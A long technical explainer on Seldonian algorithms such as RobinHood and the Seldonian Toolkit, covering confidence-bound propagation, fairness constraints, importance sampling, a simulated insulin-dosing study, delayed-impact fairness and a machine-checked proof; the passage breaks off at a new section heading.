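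RobinHood learns from records of past decisions. In the loan example, each record holds an applicant's details, the bank's decision and a reward that depends on whether the applicant repaid. This is an offline contextual bandit problem. It is offline because the algorithm only has old records, and a bandit problem because each record shows only the result of the decision the bank made. The algorithm returns a policy, which gives each applicant a probability of approval. RobinHood estimates how a new policy would have done by reweighting the old records, a technique called importance sampling.

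### Base variables

Many constraints have no readily available unbiased estimator. One example is the absolute gap between two groups' false positive rates, where a false positive is an approved applicant who doesn't repay. Even if the true rates are equal, the observed rates differ a little in almost any sample, so the observed absolute gap is on average above the true gap of zero. Ratios have a similar problem, because the average of 1/X is generally not 1 divided by the average of X.

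Stephen Giguere, one of RobinHood's designers, proposed estimating the parts of the formula instead of the whole. These parts, which UMass' *Advanced Topics* calls base variables, are named quantities such as the false positive rate for men or the mean squared error for women. Each has an unbiased estimator or a valid confidence interval. The designer supplies a list of base variables, and the user writes g(θ) using their names. The software parses the formula into a tree, with base variables and constants as the leaves, operations such as subtraction at the branching points, and g(θ) at the root.

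A base variable can have a valid bound without having an unbiased estimator. RobinHood's supplement, *Constructing Constraint Objectives for Common Fairness Definitions*, gives the example of a system that teaches personal finance to people in Maryland and Mississippi. The states' mean incomes in 2015 were $75,847 and $40,593, a gap that tutoring will not close. A user could instead require that people in each state earn, on average, within $500 of what the best available tutoring policy would achieve there. This requires an upper bound on the best policy's reward, even though the best policy is unknown.

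The supplement's solution is to compute an upper bound for every policy and take the largest. This doesn't need a union bound, even with infinitely many policies. The best policy's own bound is high enough with probability at least 1 − δ, and the largest bound is at least as high, so the error probability is at most δ. This argument doesn't apply when an algorithm searches for a model that passes a test, because a single bound that is too low can then let a bad model through.

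### Carrying intervals through a formula

Once each base variable has an interval, the algorithm works up the tree and computes an interval for each operation from the intervals below it. In the table, l and u are the lower and upper ends of an interval for a quantity z.

| Operation | Resulting interval |
|---|---|
| z₁ + z₂ | l₁ + l₂ to u₁ + u₂ |
| −z | −u to −l |
| z₁ · z₂ | smallest to largest of l₁l₂, l₁u₂, u₁l₂, u₁u₂ |
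| 1/z | 1/u to 1/l if the interval excludes zero, otherwise unbounded |
| absolute value of z | 0 to the larger of −l and u if the interval contains zero, otherwise the smaller to the larger distance of the two ends from zero |
| max(z₁, z₂) | max(l₁, l₂) to max(u₁, u₂) |

Subtraction is adding a negative, and division is multiplying by an inverse. U is the upper end of the interval at the root, and the safety test compares it with zero.

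Suppose a bank wants the false positive rates for men and women to differ by at most 10 percentage points:

g(θ) = |FPR_men − FPR_women| − 0.1.

The test data contain 2,000 men and 2,000 women who would not repay, and the candidate policy approves 12% of these men and 10% of these women. Dividing δ = 0.05 equally among the four interval ends gives each 0.0125. Hoeffding's bound then has a margin of √(ln 80 / 4000), or 0.033.

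1. The interval for men is 0.087 to 0.153, and for women 0.067 to 0.133.
2. For the difference, the lower end is 0.087 − 0.133 = −0.046 and the upper end is 0.153 − 0.067 = 0.086.
3. This interval contains zero, so the absolute value lies between 0 and 0.086.
4. Subtracting 0.1 gives U = −0.014, and the policy passes.

With 1,000 people per group and the same observed rates, the margin is 0.047. The upper bound on the absolute difference is 0.114, so U is above zero and the algorithm returns No Solution Found (NSF). At these rates, the policy passes with at least about 1,370 people per group.

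The proof uses the union bound once, at the leaves. If every base variable lies inside its interval, each rule in the table gives an interval that contains the true value of that part of the formula. Applying the rules up to the root therefore gives U ≥ g(θ). The bound can be too low only if at least one leaf interval misses its true value, and the union bound limits the probability of that to δ. Since δ is split only among the interval ends at the leaves, the number of operations in the formula doesn't affect the split.

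### How the pseudocode divides δ

The proof in the RobinHood supplement assumes that, with two base variables, each interval contains its true value with probability at least 1 − δ/2. The pseudocode next to it gives each base variable δ/2, but uses that whole amount in the formula for a one-sided bound and applies the resulting margin at both ends, instead of using δ/4 for each end. In the loan example, each end could then miss with probability 0.025 instead of 0.0125. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of the four ends misses could be as high as 10%, twice what the user asked for.

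The mistake happens to be harmless for this formula. As in the grade study, a real gap lies in only one direction, so only two of the four bounds can let a bad policy pass. The probability that either one misses is at most 5%.

But a formula can depend on both ends of the same interval, such as PR · (1 − PR), where PR is the share of positive decisions and a higher PR raises one factor and lowers the other. For such formulas, the pseudocode's margins guarantee only that the failure probability is at most 2δ. Replacing ln(1/δ) with ln(2/δ) in Hoeffding's formula corrects this and raises the margin only slightly, from 0.030 to 0.033 in the example.

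### Where the bound is looser than necessary

Interval propagation works for any formula built from these operations, but it usually gives a wider bound than one derived for a specific formula. It allows for the worst error in both groups at once, even though independent errors partly cancel. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the difference, with δ/2 for each direction, gives an upper end of 0.081 with 1,000 people per group, so the policy that interval propagation rejected at 0.114 would pass.

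Tighter intervals at the leaves also help. False positives are yes/no results, so the algorithm could use Clopper–Pearson intervals. With 1,000 people per group, these bring the upper end below 0.07 and keep the guarantee exact.

Some of the looseness comes from wasting δ. A simple implementation might divide δ in half at every operation with two inputs. The last operation in our formula subtracts the constant 0.1, so half of δ would go to a constant whose value is known. This raises the number of people needed per group from about 1,370 to about 1,590. *Variants*, the documentation of a small implementation of these algorithms, describes the fix of passing the whole δ to the other branch. The implementation also pools the shares of a variable that appears more than once. If a rate appears three times with shares of δ/2, δ/4 and δ/8, the program computes one interval for it with 7δ/8.

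The Seldonian Toolkit has similar repairs. According to *seldonian.parse_tree.parse_tree.ParseTree*, it divides δ equally among the distinct base variables, computes each interval once, and skips any endpoint that doesn't affect the upper bound at the root. Users can also set the shares themselves, for instance to give a small group more of δ, but they have to do so before seeing the test data. The gain from changing the shares is usually small because δ is inside a logarithm. With 4,000 men and 500 women in the false positive example, the best division reduces the combined margin only from 0.090 to 0.088.

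Pooling does not remove all the looseness from repeated variables. The rules treat each appearance as a separate quantity, so if z lies between 0.2 and 0.3, they put z − z between −0.1 and 0.1 instead of at zero. Rewriting a formula so that each variable appears only once can tighten the bounds. For example, precision, the share of approved applicants who repay, is TP/(TP + FP), where TP and FP are the shares of all applicants who are true and false positives. If TP is between 0.30 and 0.40 and FP between 0.10 and 0.15, the rules put precision between 0.55 and 1.00. Writing precision as 1/(1 + FP/TP) instead narrows the interval to between 0.67 and 0.80.

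Division causes the worst failures. Treatment equality, one of the definitions in the supplement, compares the ratio of false negatives to false positives in the two groups. A policy may produce so few false positives that the confidence interval for them includes zero, and then the ratio has no finite bound. RobinHood's pseudocode returns "not a number" in this case. The toolkit replaces that with plus infinity in an upper bound, so the candidate fails.

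For a limit on a ratio, the user can multiply out the denominator. "Women's approval rate is at least 80% of men's" becomes

0.8 · PR_men − PR_women ≤ 0,

which gives the same verdict as the ratio whenever the ratio has a finite bound, and still works when the interval for PR_men includes zero.

### Strings, blocks and labels

Hoag, Kostas and colleagues, in *Seldonian Toolkit* (2023), turned this method into a software package for engineers who are not specialists in machine learning. A user supplies a constraint string and a δ. The limit on differences in approval rates, for instance, looks like this:

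`abs((PR | [M]) - (PR | [F])) <= 0.15`

PR is the positive rate, and the vertical bar restricts it to a group. The Seldonian Toolkit's *Overview* lists what a string may contain: the four arithmetic operators, min, max, abs and exp, constants, one inequality sign, and built-in quantities such as error rates. If the brackets contain several attributes, the group includes only people who have all of them, so `(FPR | [F,R1]) <= 0.2` limits the false positive rate for women of one race. Each added attribute leaves fewer people in the group, which widens the interval. Developers can add new base variables, including ones that aren't means.

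Users can also drag blocks for quantities, operators and constants into a row in a graphical interface. Its buttons fill in the five fairness definitions from the classification study, and users can then edit them.

Some undesirable behaviour is easy to recognise but hard to put in a formula. Hoag and colleagues mention a chess-playing robot that broke a child's finger. For such cases, UMass describes an interface in which the user labels outcomes as bad (1) or acceptable (0). The algorithm subtracts the label under the current system from the label under the new one, and the mean of these differences is

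g(θ) = Pr(bad outcome with θ) − Pr(bad outcome with the current system).

The certificate then means that the new model does not make bad outcomes more frequent than they are under the current system. If there is no current system, the user can replace the second term with a fixed rate.

The amount of labelling depends on the task. When the records show the outcomes of past actions, the user labels only what happened. For a classifier, the user may have to label every possible prediction for every person, which means two labels per loan applicant. A regression model can make infinitely many predictions, so the user has to write a function that assigns the labels.

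### Experiments with RobinHood

Metevier and colleagues tested RobinHood on tutoring, loans and criminal recidivism. They reported that in all three it produced policies that met the constraints and earned rewards competitive with those of other bandit algorithms.

The user study for the tutoring experiment used an invented operation, A$B, which rounds A/10 up to a whole number and multiplies it by B, so 16$4 is 8. Participants read one of three tutorials and then answered ten questions. One tutorial defined the operation in code with examples, and another explained it in a convoluted way. The third gave men the straightforward definition and women a false one.

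One version of the experiment used two tutorials and the records of 1,988 people. The other used all three tutorials and the records of 2,581 people (1,403 women and 1,178 men), weighted to resemble a population of 80% men. The average score in such a population depends mostly on men, so a policy chosen to maximise it may still use the tutorial that misleads women. The constraints used each group's expected score separately, which reveals the harm to women.

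The loan experiment used German credit records of 1,000 people. Its constraint limited the difference between men's and women's approval rates to 0.23. In each of 50 trials, RobinHood received at most 400 records and set aside 60% of them for the safety test, or about 166 men and 74 women. At δ = 0.05, the Hoeffding margins for groups of this size add up to about 0.26 even under the pseudocode's generous division of δ, so no policy could have passed a test that used them. The policies that RobinHood returned must have passed a narrower, approximate bound such as Student's t, which the supplement lists as an alternative.

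The loan results also provide little evidence that the held-out test was needed. The standard bandit algorithm Offset Tree and a version of RobinHood without the test both soon began to return policies that met the constraint, which suggests that the most profitable policies already satisfied it.

Another loan experiment compared RobinHood with a method that learns online, one applicant at a time. The constraint required the lower approval rate to be at least 80% of the higher one. RobinHood kept its failure rate within the accepted 5%. According to the supplement, this comparison is not entirely fair, because RobinHood was built for existing records, and the rewards came from a simulator fitted to the loan data.

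For recidivism, Metevier and colleagues used data released by the news organisation ProPublica and compared decisions across racial groups. They trained on 40% of the records and evaluated on the rest.

### Experiments with the toolkit

The toolkit includes a library that repeats training on data sets of different sizes and plots accuracy, how often the algorithm returns a model, and how often that model breaks the constraint. In an invented house-price problem, Hoag and colleagues required similar accuracy in two zip codes. Ordinary linear regression broke this constraint at every data size, while the toolkit's models never did. However, the toolkit's models had a larger prediction error, and the algorithm needed about 1,000 houses before it returned any model.

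The Seldonian Toolkit's *Tutorial D* uses the German credit data again, this time for a classifier that predicts credit risk. The constraint requires the lower group's positive rate to be at least 90% of the higher group's, with δ = 0.05. The experiment used a Student's t bound and had 50 trials at each of 15 data sizes.

The toolkit's classifier never broke the constraint. Logistic regression often did, and so did Fairlearn at each of the four settings the developers tried. But even with 1,000 training records, the toolkit sometimes returned NSF ("no solution found"). All the trials resampled the same 1,000 records and treated them as the whole population, so the trials test the algorithm but do not show how a bank's next applicants would fare.

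A classifier that tossed a fair coin for everyone also never broke the constraint. A NeurIPS (2019) reviewer of the RobinHood paper asked why the algorithm shouldn't return a random policy instead of NSF, since a random policy would treat the groups equally. That would work if the constraint only compared decisions, but in the experiment with the misleading tutorial, choosing randomly among the three tutorials would give a third of the women a false definition. A bank may also reasonably prefer its existing rule to a coin toss.

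### More data and larger models

An algorithm that always returns NSF never breaks a constraint, so Metevier and colleagues also proved that RobinHood is consistent, meaning that the probability that it returns a policy approaches one as the amount of data grows.

The theorem assumes that some policy satisfies the constraint by a positive margin. It also assumes that g(θ) is a continuous function of the base variables, which rules out denominators that can be zero, and that the reward estimates and the confidence intervals converge to the true values. A smoothness condition on the set of policies ensures that the estimates converge for all policies simultaneously.

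The proof first shows that, with enough data, the intervals are so narrow that every unsafe policy scores worse in the search than the safe policy assumed to exist. The candidate the search returns then satisfies the constraint by a fixed margin, so g(θ) is below zero. On the test data, U converges to g(θ), so U eventually falls below zero too and the candidate passes.

One reviewer thought the existence of a safe policy was a strong assumption, but if no such policy exists, NSF is the correct answer. A bigger limitation is that the theorem gives no rate, so a user can't tell from it whether 1,000 or 1,000,000 records will be enough.

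RobinHood searches for its candidate with CMA-ES, a black-box method that tries many sets of parameters and keeps adjusting toward those that score well. In *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025), Guo, Luo and colleagues argue that such a search is hard to apply to large, high-dimensional data and that the high-probability constraint makes RobinHood too cautious. Their method uses gradients, which indicate how to change each parameter, and adjusts penalties as it runs.

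They turned a data set on drug use into a bandit problem with four actions and limited the gap in average reward between two education groups to 0.03. With records from a random policy, their method had an average reward of 0.521, compared with 0.137 for RobinHood and 0.526 with no constraint.

Choosing among the four actions at random earns about 0.25 in this problem, with almost no gap between the groups, so caution alone can't explain a reward of 0.137. With only 1,876 records, the t margin would be over 0.08 even for a random policy with no observed gap, so a safety test with a limit of 0.03 should return NSF. When no policy looks likely to pass, RobinHood's search just minimizes the upper bound. A policy that earns very little can have a low bound, because rewards that are nearly always zero vary little. The reported figures therefore seem to describe RobinHood's candidates, not policies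 that passed its test.

On a larger income data set, with 48,759 records and a limit of 0.07 on the gap between men and women, the two methods were much closer, with 0.757 for RobinHood and 0.801 for the new method. The new method also has no safety test, and its average gap exceeded the limit in three of the six drug-use settings.

The objection to black-box search applies less to the toolkit, which can also search by gradient descent and works with neural networks.

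### The certificate covers the formula as typed

The supplement states equalized odds correctly in words: the false positive rate should be the same for both groups, and so should the true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of people who would repay that the policy approves. But the formula it then gives is

g = |FPR_women − TPR_men| + |FPR_men − TPR_women| − ε.

The printed formula compares one group's false positive rate (FPR) with the other group's true positive rate (TPR). A perfect policy approves everyone who would repay and nobody who wouldn't, so both groups have an FPR of 0 and a TPR of 1. For this policy, the correct formula gives a total difference of 0, while the printed one gives 2, the largest possible value.

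The printed formula also accepts some very unfair policies. Suppose a policy approves 80% of the men who would repay and 20% of the men who wouldn't, but does the reverse for women. The printed differences are both zero, so with enough data this policy would pass for any positive ε. The certificate would be statistically sound and true of the formula as printed, but the correct differences add up to 1.2. The toolkit's tutorial has a correct version, which compares the two groups' false positive rates and, separately, their false negative rates.

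The supplement also defines the false positive rate with the wrong denominator, using the number of people who would repay instead of the number who wouldn't. If 700 applicants would repay and 300 wouldn't, and the bank approves 60 of the 300, the false positive rate is 20%, but the printed definition gives 8.6%.

A correct formula can still differ from what the user meant. In the toolkit's credit tutorial, the positive class is "high credit risk", so the positive rate is the share of people the model flags as risky. Suppose it flags 60% of men and 66% of women. The ratio of these rates is 0.91, which satisfies the limit of 0.9. If the bank lends to everyone else, it approves 40% of men and 34% of women, and the ratio of approval rates is 0.85, which is below the limit.

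The tutorial also reruns the experiment with a constraint that matches Fairlearn's definition, comparing men with everyone instead of with women. About 69% of the people in the data are men, so this compares men with a group that is mostly men. If the model flags 30% of men and 36% of women, the ratio of the men's rate to the women's is 0.83, but the ratio of the men's rate to the overall rate is 0.94.

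Even δ is easy to enter wrongly, because the Seldonian Toolkit's *Seldonian Interface GUI documentation* calls it "the confidence level" when it is the accepted probability of error. A user who wants 95% confidence and types 0.95 would be accepting a 95% probability of error.

A NeurIPS reviewer objected to the RobinHood paper's statement that the algorithm returns "fair solutions", arguing that fairness also depends on how people built the model and the context in which they use it. The reviewer saw the paper's real contribution as ensuring that a model has chosen statistical properties, and considered that valuable in itself. The examples above support this objection, since a policy that reverses its decisions for women could receive a "fairness" certificate because of a misprint.

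Users can catch many such mistakes before they collect any data by evaluating their formula on a few invented policies, such as a perfect one, a coin toss and a plainly unfair one, and checking that it accepts and rejects the ones they expect. The misprinted equalized-odds formula fails this check on the perfect policy.

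## Dosing insulin with a policy that has not been tried

A university can test a new grade predictor on old records, because the grades stay the same whatever the predictor does. A new rule for dosing insulin is harder to test, because the records show what happened after the doses a patient took, and the new rule would have chosen different ones. Trying the new rule on the patient would expose them to the risk that a safety test is meant to avoid.

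RobinHood reweighted past loans with importance sampling to handle a version of this problem with one decision per record. A person with type 1 diabetes injects insulin before every meal, and each dose affects the blood sugar that the next one has to correct. Importance sampling also works for such sequences of decisions, but it can need far more data.

### Reweighting what already happened

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action, depending on what the decision-maker can observe. For insulin, the observation might be the current blood sugar and the size of the meal, and the action is the dose. A history records the observations, actions and outcomes of one run in order. The history of a day with three meals contains three actions.

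Let β be the old policy, which produced the data, and π the new one. The importance weight of a history H is

w(H) = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | oₜ) / β(aₜ | oₜ),

where oₜ and aₜ are the observation and the action at step t. Histories that the new policy would produce more often than the old one get more weight.

In a simple example, a policy chooses one dose per day. The old policy gives a low dose 90% of the time and a high dose 10% of the time, and the new policy does the reverse. Low blood sugar occurs on 5% of low-dose days and 20% of high-dose days. In 1,000 days of records under the old policy, the expected counts are 100 high-dose days, 20 of them with low blood sugar, and 900 low-dose days, 45 of them with low blood sugar. Each high-dose day has a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each low-dose day a weight of 0.1/0.9 = 1/9. The weighted number of days with low blood sugar is 20 · 9 + 45/9 = 185, or 18.5%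 of the 1,000 days. This equals the new policy's true rate (0.9 · 20% + 0.1 · 5%), although nobody has used the new policy. The old policy's rate is 6.5%.

The same thing happens with longer histories. The probability of a history is a product of two kinds of factors: the policy's probabilities of choosing each action, and the environment's probabilities, such as the chance that a given dose leads to a given blood sugar. The environment's factors are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio, which leaves w(H). If h(H) is any outcome measured on a history, such as 1 for a bad day and 0 for a good one, then

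E_β[w(H) · h(H)] = Σ Pr_β(H) · (Pr_π(H) / Pr_β(H)) · h(H) = Σ Pr_π(H) · h(H) = E_π[h(H)].

The weighted outcome is therefore an unbiased estimator of the new policy's average outcome. A safety test can apply the same bounds to it as to any other unbiased estimator, without a model of how the patient's body works.

The derivation requires overlap, meaning that the old policy must have had some chance of taking every action the new one might take. Suppose the old policy in our example had never given a high dose. Every record would then be a low-dose day with a weight of 0.1, and the estimated rate of bad days would be 0.5% instead of 18.5%.

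Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove that when outcomes are never negative, missing overlap can only lower the average estimate. They want a lower bound on benefits, so this error is safe for their purpose. When a harm is scored as 1, the same error can make a dangerous policy look harmless. A user who can't be sure of overlap can score good days as 1 instead. In the example, the estimated rate of good days would be 9.5%, which implies only that at most 90.5% of days are bad. This bound is correct but too loose to help a doctor.

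### What several decisions cost

With the two policies above, the weight can reach 9 after one step and 9⁵ = 59,049 after five. The number of histories Hoeffding's bound needs is proportional to the square of the range of the weighted outcome, so it rises steeply with the number of steps. The table gives the number needed for a margin of 0.05 at δ = 0.05, when the outcome before weighting lies between 0 and 1.

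| Decisions per history | Largest weight | Histories needed |
|---|---|---|
| any number, same policy | 1 | 600 |
| 1 | 9 | 48,500 |
| 3 | 729 | 318 million |
| 5 | 59,049 | 2.1 trillion |

A better formula can solve only part of this problem, because the data may contain almost nothing about the new policy. If the policies choose independently at each of five steps, 92% of the new policy's histories have four or five high doses, but fewer than one in 2,000 of the old policy's histories do. A data set of 1,000 histories from the old policy has a 63% chance of containing no such history. Because the histories with large weights are then missing, the weighted average is far too low for most harms and the scatter looks small. A Student's t bound would be over-optimistic here for the same reason it was about rare failures.

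### Bounds for rare, large weights

The 2015 paper's answer is to cap the weighted outcomes. Let Xᵢ = w(Hᵢ) · r(Hᵢ), where r is a benefit between 0 and 1, and let Yᵢ be the smaller of Xᵢ and a cap c. Capping can only lower an average, so a lower bound on the mean of Y is also a lower bound on the mean of X. And since Y lies between 0 and c, the margin depends on c instead of on the largest possible weight. With a single cap, the bound is

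Ȳ − √(2V · ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c · ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)),

where Ȳ and V are the sample mean and variance of the capped values. This is the Maurer–Pontil bound from earlier, applied to the capped data.

A high cap makes the last term large, while a low one discards too much of the benefit. Thomas and colleagues choose the cap c using 5% of the histories and compute the bound on the other 95%, for the same reason that a Seldonian algorithm tests its candidate on fresh data.

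They compared four bounds using 100,000 histories, each with 20 decisions, from mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The weighted outcomes averaged 0.191, and the largest was about 316, although values above a billion were possible.

| Bound | What the margin depends on | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | largest possible value | −5,831,000 |
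| Maurer–Pontil | largest possible value, scatter | −129,703 |
| Anderson | largest observed value | 0.055 |
| Capped (2015) | chosen cap, scatter | 0.154 |

The true average can't be below zero, so the first two bounds add nothing to what the user already knew.

Their second test, in online advertising, used a simulator fitted to data from a large company's website. The policy made 20 decisions per visitor about which kind of advertisement to show. The old policy averaged about 0.0765 clicks per visitor, and the new one about 0.086. With 2 million histories, the capped bound was 0.077, just enough to certify an improvement. A patient who produces one history a day would need about 5,500 years to supply that many, whereas the website had several hundred thousand visitors a day and could collect them within a couple of weeks.

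Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, built a learning algorithm on this kind of evaluation. The user sets a performance floor and a δ, and the algorithm returns a policy below the floor with probability at most δ. Later work mostly tried to reduce the amount of data needed. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) notes that exact bounds can require prohibitive amounts of data in fields such as robotics, and that approximate bounds from the bootstrap need less. The bootstrap draws many new samples from the existing data and measures how much the estimate varies among them. It doesn't help when important histories are missing from the data, because it can only draw histories that are already there.

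Better estimators also make tighter bounds possible. Thomas and Brunskill's *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* extends the doubly robust estimator, which uses the weighted data to correct a model's predictions. The extended estimator's mean squared error was often orders of magnitude lower than that of earlier methods, although a small average error is not itself a guarantee.

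### The diabetes simulation

The *Science* article's third example, after regression and classification, is an insulin dosing rule for type 1 diabetes. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, which does damage over the years, while too much can lower it enough to cause confusion, coma or death. Thomas and colleagues ran the whole study on virtual patients in T1DMS, a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal trials for early tests of diabetes treatments.

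Before each meal, a bolus calculator computes the dose:

dose = (blood sugar − target) / CF + (carbohydrates in the meal) / CR.

A doctor has to find the settings CR and CF for each patient. With a blood sugar of 158 mg/dL, a target of 108, a 60-gram meal, CR = 10 and CF = 12.5, the dose is 4 + 6 = 10 units. Lowering CR to 8.5 raises the dose to about 11 units.

In the main experiment, the doctor's initial ranges are 8.5 to 11 for CR and 10 to 15 for CF. Each morning, the system draws a pair of settings at random from these ranges and keeps it for the day. For this virtual patient, CR values near 10 work well and values near 8.5 often cause low blood sugar, but the doctor does not know this, and it is not built into the algorithm.

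The algorithm considers 27 smaller ranges, each covering a quarter of the original area. A new policy draws its settings from one of them. It draws them once a day, so each day's importance weight is a single ratio instead of a product over steps. The weight is 4 for days whose settings fall inside the smaller range and 0 for the others. If the system had drawn new settings at each of three meals, the largest weight would have been 64. The algorithm uses a variant of importance sampling that leaves out the days with zero weight and rescales the rest so that each counts once. The basic estimate for a candidate policy is therefore the average over the days whose settings fell inside its range.

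The constraint compares each candidate with the current policy:

g(θ) = (average low-sugar penalty under θ) − (average low-sugar penalty under the current policy).

The penalty grows with the square of how far glucose falls below 108 mg/dL, so a minute at 60 counts about seven times as much as a minute at 90. A user without such a formula could label bad days instead, as in the labelling interface described earlier.

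The current policy's true average is also unknown, so the algorithm computes a bound for it as well as for each of the 27 candidates, each with an error probability of 0.05/28. By the union bound, all 28 hold at once with probability at least 95%. The algorithm can then use all the data to test every candidate, and it returns the one with the best estimated overall score among those that pass. This works because the list is short and fixed in advance, but with a large sample, each bound's margin is about 1.8 times as wide as it would be for a single test. The bounds use Student's t, so the algorithm is quasi-Seldonian.

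### Results on virtual patients

There were 200 trials for each amount of data. The algorithm sometimes returned a new policy after one month and always did after about five. It never returned one that made low blood sugar more common. With no violations in 200 trials, the Clopper–Pearson bound on the violation rate is 1.5%, well below the 5% allowed.

For comparison, Thomas and colleagues ran the same search without the constraint. This baseline picks the range with the best estimated overall score, which penalises low blood sugar twice as heavily as high. It always returned a new policy, and with little data that policy often made low blood sugar more common. Its violation rate did not fall below 5% until roughly 75 days. The heavier penalty on low blood sugar was not enough to prevent the earlier violations.

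The constrained algorithm also began to return policies frequently at around 75 days. Thomas and colleagues take this as a sign that the guarantee requires little extra data. The baseline had become fairly safe by about then even without a guarantee, but a doctor using it would have no way of knowing that 75 days was enough for this patient.

The earliest certificates depend heavily on the t approximation, because after a month a candidate range contains only seven or eight days on average. The experiment also used a second virtual patient, similar but not identical to the first. The algorithm used predictions for this patient as a control variate, to cancel part of the day-to-day noise. The predictions were not good enough for choosing a dose, since the best settings for the second patient caused frequent low blood sugar in the first. Without the control variate, violations were more frequent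 but still well below 5%.

The new policies increased the time spent with high blood sugar, which the constraint did not cover. When Thomas and colleagues constrained high blood sugar instead, the algorithm returned No Solution Found (NSF) in all 32 trials. They found that each of the 27 candidates either increased the time with high blood sugar or made the overall score worse. In another experiment, where the doctor's initial range was much worse, the algorithm reduced both low and high blood sugar.

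Constraining the time spent below 70 mg/dL took more data than constraining the original penalty, probably because most minutes contribute nothing to that time. Thomas and colleagues repeated the experiments on all ten of the simulator's virtual adults, with 32 trials each, and reported violation rates well below 5% throughout.

The constraint is relative to the current policy, so if the doctor's range causes frequent low blood sugar, a new range that causes slightly less will pass. The certificate also doesn't cover data collection. The algorithm can only learn about other settings if the patient's settings vary, and in this experiment some of the settings used were in the dangerous part of the range. Thomas and colleagues warn against using their algorithm for treatment as it stands. A real system would also have to account for exercise and for insulin still active from earlier doses.

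### A second version, with an open simulator

The Seldonian Toolkit's *Example* repeats the study with simglucose, an open-source simulator. Its developers chose a virtual patient with relatively stable blood sugar, because many other patients' blood sugar reached physically impossible values within hours at any reasonable settings. In 100 trials per data size, their algorithm never broke the constraint, while the baseline sometimes broke it with up to 100 days of data. The algorithm first returned policies at about 15 days of data, but needed about 1,000 days to return one in every trial.

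This version's early results are less convincing for two reasons. First, the safety test gets half of the data, and the new range covers a third of the old one, so 15 days of data would give the test two or three relevant days. That is far too few for an approximate bound to be reliable when the penalty is occasionally extreme. Second, the constraint compares the new policy with a fixed number, −5.4, which the developers obtained by simulating 5,000 days under the old policy. Collecting that many days from a real patient would take almost 14 years.

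The developers first let the algorithm choose both the size and position of the new range. It kept shrinking the range until only a few days were left inside, because a handful of lucky days can have an excellent average. Penalising small ranges did not fully solve this, so they set a fixed size.

### Harm that appears after the decision

Low blood sugar shows up within a day. The effects of a loan can take years, and a rule that looks fair on the day of the decision may leave people worse off later. Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, apply importance sampling to this problem with an algorithm called ELF. Their main example is a bank whose records contain each applicant's details, the old classifier's prediction, and the applicant's savings rate two years later. The constraint function for a group is

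g(θ) = τ − E[later savings rate under θ, for people in the group],

where τ is the level that the bank wants to maintain. ELF multiplies each person's savings rate by the new classifier's probability of making the recorded prediction, divided by the old classifier's probability of making it. There is one prediction per person, so the weight has a single factor. The rest is the familiar design of candidate selection and safety test.

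Besides overlap, the proof assumes that a prediction has the same effect on a given person whichever classifier made it. This could fail if the effect depends on how many others get the same decision. For example, a loan to open a café helps the borrower less if the new classifier also approves three other cafés on the same street. The proof also assumes that conditions have not changed since the data were collected. Weber and colleagues point out that this is a bigger problem for delayed effects than for immediate ones, because the records are necessarily old by the time anyone can use them.

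They tested ELF on data about young people leaving foster care in the United States. The classifier predicts whether someone will have a full-time job. The data do not record what such predictions did to people's lives, so the researchers invented a delayed impact:

impact = α · prediction + (1 − α) · random noise,

where the noise has a different distribution for Black and White people. The constraints required that the average impact for each group be at least as high as under the old classifier, with δ = 0.1 for each. In 500 trials with α = 0.9, ELF never returned a model that broke either constraint. It returned no models with fewer than 1,000 people, and with 4,096 it returned one 91% of the time. At 1,000 people its accuracy was 83%, compared with over 90% for the other methods, but the gap narrowed as the data grew. Standard logistic regression and several methods for enforcing conventional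 fairness definitions always broke at least one of the constraints.

The comparison is less informative than it looks. Under the invented formula, a group's average impact is α times its share of positive predictions, plus a constant that no classifier can change. Both constraints therefore only require the new classifier to predict a job for at least as large a share of each group as the old one did. The other methods were not designed to meet this requirement. The experiment shows that ELF can find and certify such a relationship without knowing the formula, but it provides no evidence about real delayed effects.

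Weber and colleagues also set τ to the old classifier's average impact in the records and treat it as exact, much as the toolkit does with −5.4, so their guarantee doesn't account for uncertainty in that average. The diabetes algorithm avoids this problem by computing a separate bound on the current policy.

### A proof checked by computer

Importance sampling involves several steps where a proof on paper could hide a missing condition. Yeager, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanizing Soundness of Off-Policy Evaluation*, wrote the argument in HOL4, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. The main theorem is a lower bound on the new policy's average return, which is a sum of rewards over a history. For n independent histories, with probability at least 1 − δ,

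(1/n) · Σ w(Hᵢ) · r(Hᵢ) − √(ln(1/δ) · Σ (uᵢ − lᵢ)² / (2n²)) ≤ E_π[r(H)],

where r is the return and the weighted return of history i lies between lᵢ and uᵢ. This is Hoeffding's bound with a separate range for each history, because different old policies may have produced them.

The proof follows the derivation above. It replaces an average over the new policy's histories with a weighted average over the old policy's, cancels the environment's probabilities, and removes the unobserved parts of the environment. It then averages over the n histories and applies Hoeffding's inequality, which the team also had to prove in HOL4. The development is about 10,000 lines long, and its two main parts took roughly five person-months.

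The theorem is also more general than the earlier hand proofs, which covered either discrete actions or continuous ones. It also covers mixtures of the two, which can arise in insulin dosing. If the system adds random noise to each dose but caps the deviation at a fixed amount, doses between the two extremes vary continuously, while each extreme dose has a positive probability of its own. Yeager and colleagues report no big surprises, since the theorem needs the same conditions that researchers were already using, such as overlap and bounded weighted returns.

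The theorem covers only Hoeffding's bound, which is too wide to be useful in most of the examples above. The diabetes experiment used Student's t, which can't be proved exact for data that aren't normal. Yeager and colleagues leave tighter bounds to future work, along with a proof that the software computes the formula correctly.

HOL4 checked the theorem but not the comment that follows it. The comment combines the lower bound for the new policy with an upper bound for the old one, which fails with probability at most ε, to give a probability of at least (1 − δ)(1 − ε) that the new policy is better. This is right if the two bounds come from independent data. If they come from the same data, the union bound gives only 1 − δ − ε. When δ and ε are both 5%, the results differ only slightly, at 90.25% and 90%.

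### When the records are wrong

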